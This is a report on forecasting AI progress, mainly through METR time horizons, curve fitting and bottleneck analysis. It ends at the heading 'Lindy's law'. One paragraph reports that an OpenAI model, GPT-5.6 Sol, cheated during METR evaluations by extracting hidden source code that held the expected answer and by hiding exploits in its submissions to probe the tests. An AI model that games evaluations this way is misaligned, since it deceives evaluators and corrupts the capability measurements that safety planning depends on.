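# Forecasting AI progress by extending trends or by finding bottlenecks

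## Two ways to forecast AI progress

Forecasting AI progress means estimating when AI systems will be able to do something they cannot yet do reliably. The dates matter for safety planning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many of the leading developers have promised to match their safety measures to what their systems can do. A developer that needs a year to build a safeguard therefore has to start a year before the system gains the ability that requires it.

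Forecasters predict AI progress in two main ways. Some use extrapolation: they measure what AI systems could do in past years, plot the results against time and extend the curve into the future. Others look for bottlenecks, the particular weaknesses that keep today's systems from doing a job, and ask how soon somebody could fix them. Both methods can be applied to the question of when an AI system will carry out, unaided, a software project that would take a skilled programmer a month.

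Forecasting by extending a trend requires a measurement to start from. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026 it was about 12 hours, according to Ajeya Cotra of METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Four more doublings would raise it to 192 hours, which is more than a month of work (about 167 hours). At seven months per doubling, that would happen in mid-2028. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would move the date to spring 2027. Both dates depend on an uncertain starting point, since Cotra's 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate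 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Someone looking for bottlenecks starts instead from what the project requires. A person has to find out what the client wants, choose a design, put the program into service and keep it running, and METR's tasks test none of this, as the blog Muratbuffalo (2026) notes in a review of the METR paper. A new employee takes about a month to pick up enough unwritten context to be useful, and the AI system would have to pick it up too. Current language models do not learn permanently from their work, a weakness that Ethan Mollick stresses in *The Shape of AI*. Their judgement also lags. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On this method, the month-long project becomes possible when somebody has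 solved the last of these problems. That could be soon if lasting memory takes a year of ordinary engineering, or much later if it takes an idea that nobody has had yet, and a chart of task lengths does not show which is the case.

The two methods assume different things about how abilities grow. Extending the curve makes sense if engineers keep removing obstacles at about the same pace as before, whatever the next obstacle is. METR's own data provide some evidence of this. Kwa and colleagues examined failed attempts by two OpenAI models and found that the older one, GPT-4, got stuck repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, while the newer o1 did so in 2 of 32. This weakness had mostly gone, and the curve had continued upwards. Looking for bottlenecks makes more sense if long projects need several distinct abilities at once, so that lacking any one of them makes the whole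 project fail. However, in *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one commenter doubts that anything so discrete is missing and suggests that many continuous factors could each help a system plan further ahead.

### Linear, exponential and logistic growth

The date forecast by extending a trend depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In each period, a quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount, and one that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows and flattens towards a ceiling. In the table, all three start at 1. The linear quantity gains 1 each period, the exponential one doubles, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 100.

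| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Logistic | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 72.1 |

With a starting value $a$ and a doubling time $d$, the exponential row follows $y = a \cdot 2^{t/d}$. The logistic row adds a ceiling $K$:

$$y = \frac{K}{1 + (K/a - 1)\cdot 2^{-t/d}}$$

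After one period, the linear, logistic and exponential curves are too close to tell apart. After four, the straight line is far below the other two, but the logistic value is only 13% below the exponential one, a gap that ordinary measurement error can hide. By period 8, the logistic value is less than a third of the exponential one. A forecaster who has data only up to period 4 is therefore unlikely to detect the ceiling from them, and needs some other reason to expect one. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all of the growth processes they discuss have a limited carrying capacity, so a logistic model may fit better in the long run.

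People who extend a series by eye tend to draw a straight line, even when the series grows exponentially. *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) reports an experiment in which most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years and so grossly underestimated the final balance. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* describes earlier experiments in which people asked to continue an exponential series accounted for only a small part of its exponent. The error was considerably smaller when the series was reversed so that the numbers fell. Critics have since faulted the design of some of that early work, but later experiments with other designs also found the tendency. One likely cause is that people neglect compounding, so they keep adding the last increase when they should multiply by the same ratio each time. A short stretch of any smooth curve also looks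 nearly straight, which makes the error easier to make.

With AI the error can be enormous. Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of GPT-2 (2019) at 2 seconds and that of o3 (2025) at 110 minutes. A straight line between those two points rises by about 18 minutes a year and would take more than 500 years to reach a month of work. Hardly anybody would defend that forecast if it were stated explicitly, but it is easy to make a vaguer version of it by remembering how much chatbots improved last year and expecting about the same improvement again. Plotting the data on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, turns exponential growth into a straight line and reduces the bias.

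The shape of a trend also depends on what the vertical axis measures. A percentage score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, cannot pass 100, so its curve must flatten even if the systems keep improving. A time horizon has no such maximum. The same systems can therefore seem to be slowing down on one chart and improving rapidly on another. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that to say AI is improving exponentially, one needs a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, and that no such scale of AI capability exists. If he is right, it makes sense to say that the time horizon doubles every seven months, but "AI gets twice as good every seven months" has no clear meaning. Forecasts about month-long tasks are less vulnerable to this objection than most,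 because they are about task length itself.

### Three things called a bottleneck

The word "bottleneck" causes trouble because people use it for at least three sorts of obstacle.

One kind of bottleneck is a weakness in the AI system itself, such as the lack of lasting memory. Mollick adds that language models still read medical images too poorly to replace doctors, and are too agreeable to replace therapists, who sometimes have to push back. Such a weakness prevents a system from doing some tasks while leaving it excellent at others. It may not show up on a capability curve at all. For example, a test that a system finishes in one sitting does not penalise it for forgetting everything the next day.

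An input limit is a shortage of computing power, data, electricity or money that slows progress in nearly all areas of AI. If developers cannot get enough chips to train the next model, coding, translation and medical advice all improve later than they would have. The most direct recent check for such limits comes from METR, whose staff examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, between August and October 2026. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that they saw no sign that computing power, data or algorithms would greatly slow progress over the following 12 months. They had little confidence in this conclusion because they had changed their minds about the possible obstacles several times during the work. It also covers only one company and one year, which is too little to support a forecast for 2030.

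The remaining kind of obstacle lies in the outside world. Mollick's example is drug development. Even if AI produced ten times as many promising drug candidates, clinical trials would still have to recruit patients, dose them and follow them for as long as the drug takes to act, and the US Food and Drug Administration would still require people to review the applications. The number of approved drugs would then depend on the trials and the reviewers, however capable the AI became.

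The month-long software project can run into all three. An AI system that loses track of decisions it made in the first week has a weakness. A developer that cannot buy the computing power to train a better system has met an input limit. If the system writes the program perfectly but the bank that ordered it takes six weeks to approve new software, the delay is in the outside world. The bank's delay affects the date when anyone benefits, but not the date when AI can do the project. People who argue about "AI timelines" often differ in which of these dates they mean.

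From here on, "bottleneck" means a weakness in the AI system, because the forecasts compared below disagree mainly about such weaknesses. They are not always easy to distinguish from shortages. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well where a computer can check the answer and badly where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Poor research judgement could therefore be classed as a weakness or as a shortage of usable feedback. It makes more sense to call it a weakness, because the shortage affects only some abilities.

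### Early and late forecasts from either method

Extending a trend doesn't always give an earlier date than looking for bottlenecks. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. He extended their answers forward and estimated that the rest would take a century or longer, according to Ege Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). Kwa and colleagues at METR also extended a trend, and their central estimate for when AI could do month-long software tasks was mid-2029, or probably 2027 if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued. The two forecasts differ partly because human-level ability in general is much harder to reach than the ability to do software work.

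Forecasters can also disagree widely on the same question. The LessWrong post on METR's data extends the same points in three ways: a doubling every seven months, a doubling every 3.5 months, and a fast stretch that slows back to seven months by the end of 2026. Using different data moves the date even more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam uses data on real work inside AI companies instead of benchmarks. He finds that AI systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after some adjustments of his own, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark estimates are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure. That is about five doublings, so at seven months per doubling, performance on real work would trail the benchmarks by roughly three years. Naam thinks the lag is longer, because the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October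 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Like METR, he relies on measured trends, but his data point to a later date.

Forecasts based on lists of weaknesses vary just as widely. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems as competently as a human. It names six missing pieces, including continual learning (lasting learning from experience after training), data efficiency and reliability. The post claims that language models have made no progress on any of them, and it treats AGI as being as far away as the solutions, whose arrival nobody can predict. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, by Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott (2025), expects mostly business-as-usual research and engineering to supply what is missing. Khoja later gave a 50% chance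 that an AI system will score at least 95 on a test-based definition of AGI, which he helped write, by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. That definition may be easier to meet than the forum post's, but the forecasts differ mostly because of disagreement about how hard the missing pieces are to build.

The same weakness can be a reason to expect slow progress or fast progress. Mollick, who advises readers to watch bottlenecks rather than benchmarks, thinks that lasting memory may be harder to build than researchers expect. If so, AI could stay superhuman at some work and useless at closely related work for years. He also points out that companies work on whatever visibly holds their systems back. Mathematical ability, for example, improved rapidly once the lack of it had become an obvious barrier. A forecaster who has correctly identified the missing ability therefore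 still needs another way to estimate whether it is ten months or ten years away.

### The outside view and the inside view

Extending trends and finding bottlenecks roughly match an older distinction in forecasting, between the outside view and the inside view. A forecaster taking the outside view judges a case from similar past cases and trends, while one taking the inside view judges it from its own details. The distinction grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on why people misjudge how long their plans will take. For example, a manager estimating how long a piece of software will take to write can look up how long the last twenty took, or add up the days needed for each part of this one. Extending a capability curve resembles the first method, and listing what AI systems lack and estimating how long each fix will take resembles the second.

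The match is loose, however, because a capability curve is the history of a single case that has not ended, while the last twenty software projects are twenty cases with known endings. To learn how often such curves continue, a forecaster would have to collect other technologies' curves and see what became of them. Forecasters also use judgement about the details when they choose which measure to plot, how far back to begin and what shape to fit. In the Alignment Forum discussion, one of the METR paper's writers says the team made no forecast with a shrinking doubling time because the data were not enough to determine whether each doubling should come 10% or 20% faster than the last. The choice would have rested mostly on prior belief.

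A forecaster who starts from a list of weaknesses can still use the outside view. For example, they might use the inside view to identify the lack of lasting memory as the obstacle, then estimate how long it will persist from how long earlier weaknesses of AI systems lasted once companies began working on them in earnest. This estimate doesn't require evaluating the technical proposals for fixing memory.

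Erdil, who argues that extrapolation fails for tasks AI cannot yet do at all, makes yet another distinction, between extrapolation and reasoning from first principles. The latter estimates the difficulty of a task from the resources of the human brain, the training data available and how hard it is to tell a system whether it has succeeded. This is an inside view, but it doesn't require identifying any weakness of current systems. His best-known example is Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^16 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for 2029. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain came from first principles, but he got the year by extending Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the power of computer chips, by three decades.

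## Fitting a capability curve and reading a date from it

A forecaster who extends a trend has to choose what to measure, what shape of curve to fit, how much past data to fit it to and what level counts as arrival. After that, the date is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the measure stands at $H_0$ on date $t_0$, doubles every $d$ days and has to reach $H^*$. Then the forecast date is

$$T = t_0 + d \cdot \log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

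The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and multiplying it by the doubling time $d$ gives the number of days. METR's time horizons are a good example of how much the earlier choices matter, because METR publishes enough detail for outsiders to redo the calculation with different choices.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took when checking the task. Each task has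 to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row would still count as a one-hour task.

The AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. A strong system passes nearly all the short tasks and few of the long ones. METR (2026), in a March note on its statistical model, describes this decline with a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. In a slightly rearranged form, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

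$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each system. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon, $h \cdot (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $h$ is 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6. On this curve, the model has a 66% chance of finishing a four-hour task and a 17% chance of finishing a 167-hour one. METR's suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, so nobody can check the 17% figure.

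The horizon describes how much human labour an AI system replaces, according to a January note by METR (2026) on the limits of the measure. People often mistake it for the time the system can work alone, but the system usually finishes much faster. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the system has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives a system two-hour tasks may therefore find that it fails at certain kinds however often it tries.

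### From a horizon to a date

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with doubling times for three windows of data. The table below uses these doubling times to extend the trend from Opus 4.6 at the start of February 2026 to 167 hours, a month of full-time work. This takes 3.8 doublings at 50% success and about 7.2 at 80%, because the 80% horizon starts at only 70 minutes. The last column assumes that the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, which is roughly what METR has found.

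| Data used | Doubling time | Days to a 167-hour horizon at 50% | Date at 50% | Date at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 747 | February 2028 | December 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 497 | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 337 | January 2027 | October 2027 |

All six dates come from one model and one set of tasks, yet they span nearly three years, and most would be defensible in a debate about when AI will do a month's work. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by ten months on the fastest trend and by nearly two years on the slowest. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. It also says it cannot measure horizons at 99%, because that would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length.

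The table also combines numbers from before and after a correction. On 3 March 2026 METR removed a term from its model that had made the fitted curves too shallow. This lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the January doubling times do not, so they are probably a little too short. The horizon doubles about eight times in two years at the fastest pace, and cutting the last value by 20% removes about a third of one doubling. That lengthens the doubling time by roughly 4% and moves the earliest date in the table only about two weeks later.

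### How wrong the date could be

An error in the starting horizon shifts the forecast date by the same amount however distant the target is. If the true horizon is half the estimate, reaching the target takes one extra doubling. An error in the doubling time is added again with every doubling, so the error in the date grows with the distance to the target.

METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which leaves 5.0 doublings to go at the low end and 1.3 at the high end. At 131 days per doubling, the date could fall anywhere from July 2026 to November 2027. The doubling time has its own interval, from 107 to 161 days, which by itself would put the date between March and October 2027. Treating the two errors as independent gives a combined range of about July 2026 to December 2027. They are not quite independent, since both come from the same tasks, but the range is a fair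 guide to the statistical error.

That range doesn't account for uncertainty about which time window to fit. Fitting the data since 2019 moves the central date to February 2028, outside the range. A forecaster who reports only the statistical interval leaves out an uncertainty at least as large.

The doubling time has held up better than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double but the doubling time stays the same.

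An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. METR's January note also warns that most of the long tasks have no human times, so a consistent error in estimating their length could make the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

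### Choosing the window

A long window has more data and covers slow periods as well as several changes in how developers build AI systems. A short window makes sense if something has changed permanently. The first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, came out in 2024. If that kind of training still drives progress, the pace of 2020 is little help in predicting 2027. The choice of window depends on whether the cause of the recent speed will last, and we can't tell that from the data.

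Shorter windows also contain fewer points and depend more on which tasks are in the suite. When METR moved to the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, so the line became steeper even though the models had not changed. METR suspects that the new tasks cover a slightly different range of difficulty. It published no confidence interval for the window since 2024. The figure since 2019 has a different weakness. Its three earliest points come from the old suite because METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new one.

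There is now a case for starting the window even later. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's review of Anthropic's internal data also showed the company's test scores rising about twice as fast from around October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A forecaster who starts a new window at every upward bend will always get the fastest available pace, and some bends are chance. This one, though, has a year of data behind it and a proposed cause. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, although Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning for that number from the public report. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs. On their account, the steeper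 trend lasts only as long as those inputs keep growing, so a forecaster who chooses a window is also taking a view on input limits.

### Choosing the shape

METR uses an exponential because it fit the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. It rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. Some forecasters expect each doubling to come faster than the last. The January note warns that in the AI Futures Project's timelines model, changing only the setting for this effect can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

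The curve's shape matters differently when the measure is a percentage. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026. A forecaster working in May 2026 could have drawn a straight line through those two points, rising 4.3 percentage points a month and reaching 97.6% around April 2027.

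The usual objection to this is that the last few problems in a set tend to be the hardest, so progress should slow near the top. Fitting a straight line to the log-odds of the score allows for this, because the line corresponds to a logistic curve that levels off towards 100%. The log-odds of a score $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 100%. The two scores have log-odds of −2.94 and −0.08, a rise of 0.29 a month. The line reaches 3.71, the log-odds of 97.6%, around June 2027.

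GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 97.6% in September 2026. Both forecasts predicted that score at least seven months too late, and the more careful one missed by more. An exponential fitted to the percentages would have reached the score in August 2026, closer than either forecast. But it would also have passed 100% about three days later, so its close date doesn't show that an exponential was the right shape.

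Two points are weak evidence for any of these three curves. Each curve has two adjustable numbers, so it passes through both points exactly, and the forecaster can't use the fit to judge whether the curve is right. A difference of one solved problem also changes the date. A score of about 5% on the original 50 problems means two or three were solved, and the log-odds line reaches 97.6% in May 2027 if it was two and in July 2027 if it was three.

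Epoch also changed the test in between, publishing a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A system that correctly solves a problem whose official answer is wrong gets no credit, so the older scores may have been too low. Suppose, for illustration, that no system could score on a fifth of the original problems. The first two results would then be about 6% and 60% of the valid problems. The straight line would reach 97.6% in December 2026, and the log-odds line would reach it around the end of March 2027. An error of that size would explain part of the miss. The rest would have to come from a real acceleration, or from the remaining problems being easier than one would expect of the last to be solved.

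A forecast based on much more data also underestimated progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns tasks that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the forecasters had estimated that time horizons on such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Five months after their last data point, they estimated that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. They could not be more exact because Astra had nearly saturated their tasks.

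### At the edge of the measure

A time horizon has no maximum, but it is estimated from tasks of limited length. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

Once a system passes most of the long tasks, very little data remains to show where its success rate falls to 50%, and the estimate becomes sensitive to details that should hardly matter. For example, METR's March note reports that Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The 50% horizon fell because the original curve had to be shallow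 to fit the occasional failures on easy tasks, and a shallow curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

A few individual tasks have as much influence. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. Starting from the lower figure, the forecast requires about three quarters of a doubling more, which takes 97 days at the pace since 2023. That delay is tolerable in a forecast about month-long work, but anyone comparing two models released a few weeks apart could easily mistake a difference like this for progress.

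By spring 2026 the suite was running out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a wide interval, and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This result confirms that the trend had not stopped, but it is almost useless for estimating the slope, because horizons of 20 hours and 60 hours would both fit and imply very different growth rates.

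Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests. Suppose a model honestly solves four long tasks out of ten, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if the evaluator discards those attempts. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so whether tasks of this length fall within it depends on the scoring rule. METR got three values for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of a single point to put on the curve.

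METR responded by building harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents the results. Newsroom America reports that the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results, citing the technology publication The Information. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles about every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, so they deserve some caution.

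They still allow a rough check on the table of dates. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the three doubling times predict a horizon of about 25, 37 or 64 hours by early September, when Astra came out. A working week is about 40 hours, which is closest to the 37 hours predicted from the data since 2023. The intervals are wide enough that none of the three is clearly wrong, and the change of tasks makes the comparison even less exact. Restarting the calculation from 40 hours in September 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, puts the month-long task in April 2027.

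### From benchmark tasks to real work

The April 2027 date applies to tasks like METR's, which leave out much of what a client's project involves. The people whose times METR used as the human baseline lacked background knowledge of the tasks, so experienced staff would often do the same work much faster. METR also found that the AI systems it tested did worse on messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

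The kind of work matters at least as much. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. It found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the systems perceived the screen poorly. That gap is about five to seven doublings, so if the horizons for software and visual computer use grow at the same rate, visual computer use would trail by at least 15 months on the fastest trend and by up to three and a half years on the slowest.

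OpenAI has published success rates for its own researchers' tasks, which are among the least benchmark-like data available. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% by the autumn. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also differed widely by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

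Fitting METR's kind of curve to these two groups of tasks puts the 50% point at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in the autumn, which means it doubled about every five months. At this pace, the horizon would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2029, two years later than the benchmark trend suggests. The 80% point hardly moves, from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a long extrapolation, far below the shortest tasks in either group, but it agrees with Ramez Naam's adjusted estimate of 16 minutes and with his finding that growth at 80% has been slow. The agents improved mostly at longer tasks that they had usually failed, and much less in reliability on short ones.

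In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found a similar shortfall at Epoch AI. She tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on its index of general capability.

Data from real work have their own bias, however. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. If staff now give them harder tasks of the same length, the success rate rises more slowly than the agents' ability, and a curve fitted to that rate gives a date that is too late.

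## Judging how long a trend will last

Extending a trend only works while the trend lasts, and no quantity can keep doubling for ever. If METR's 12-hour horizon of February 2026 doubled every seven months, then by the end of 2048 an AI system would complete single tasks as long as all the paid work humanity does in a year (about 3.5 billion people at 2,000 hours each). The growth will slow before then, or the measure will stop being meaningful. Sceptics of fast forecasts sum this up in the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (another name for logistic curves).

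In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander agrees that every exponential ends, but he objects to people using this to dismiss a forecast without saying when the trend will end. He argues that the trend could easily pass the level that worries the forecaster before it levels off.

Alexander collects cases in which experts expected a trend to flatten and it didn't. The United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates would level off, but in country after country they went on falling at the same pace. The World Energy Outlook, which the International Energy Agency publishes every year, kept forecasting that solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts were badly wrong, so they don't show how often predicted slowdowns fail to happen. Someone who extended the accelerating growth of world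 population in the 1960s would have made the opposite mistake, because the growth rate peaked that decade and has since fallen by more than half.

Whether the slogan "exponential growth can't last" applies to AI progress also depends on the measure. Lewis notes that Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rises in a roughly straight line over the same period that time horizons rise exponentially. A straight line can flatten too, but the slogan gives no reason to expect that.

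### The Wharton fit

Alexander's favourite miss is about AI itself. In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania and its Wharton School, took METR's horizons for 15 leading models and fitted the curve

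$$h(d) = \gamma \cdot \sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $h$ is the horizon of a model released on date $d$, and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where $h$ is half of $\gamma$. METR had reported that a logistic fit put this point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

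Their paper gives no value for the ceiling, but we can estimate its upper limit. The fitted curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and it typically misses METR's values by only about five minutes. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so half the ceiling must be less than about that, and the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours.

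New measurements cast doubt on the forecast before the paper appeared. The paper is dated 9 February 2026, but its data ended with a model released in November 2025. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December, with a horizon that *How to game the METR plot* gives as 4 hours 49 minutes, and GPT-5.2 on 4 February, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists at about 5.9 hours. The intervals around both estimates were wide enough to include the ceiling. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Opus 4.6, whose horizon is now estimated at 11 hours 59 minutes.

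Measurement differences could explain much of the curve's error in February. METR had changed its task suite, and GPT-5 scored 55% higher on the new one. A matching increase would raise the curve's ceiling to about seven hours. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable ways of fitting success rates lower recent horizons by up to 35%, which would bring Opus 4.6 down to just under eight hours. With both adjustments, Opus 4.6 was only slightly above the ceiling. But the horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May was too far above it for these adjustments to explain.

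The fit went wrong partly because Ge and colleagues minimised squared error in the horizon itself. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for any model. With Ge and colleagues' method, a curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of five minutes would be wrong by a factor of about 150, yet this would count no more than a five-minute error on GPT-5. The latest models therefore determine nearly all of the fit. Their horizons also fell in a range where the test has few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where most of 2025's measured progress took place.

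Even a better-designed fit would have struggled to find a ceiling. In the table of growth curves near the start of this report, the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 had reached 13.9 by period 4. A forecaster who knew the starting value and early doubling time exactly, and estimated the ceiling from that one measurement, would get 54 if the measurement were 10% too low and 330 if it were 10% too high. METR's confidence intervals are much wider than that, often spanning a factor of two in each direction. METR gives the instability of such ceiling estimates as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that the choice between straight, accelerating and saturating curves rests mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

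Ge and colleagues admit much of this. They call continued exponential growth plausible, say they are not offering a rigorous forecast, and list the in-sample fit as a key limitation, so Alexander is a little unfair to summarize them as forecasting a plateau. However, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. It also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts, and their own fit shows that these are needed.

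A bend could also come from the measure instead of the AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results without assuming that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. It found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises steadily at most other lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Systems that improved steadily would move quickly through the easy stretch and then appear to slow down. Instead, the horizon has grown faster than its long-run average since February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch at about an hour.

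### Lindy's law

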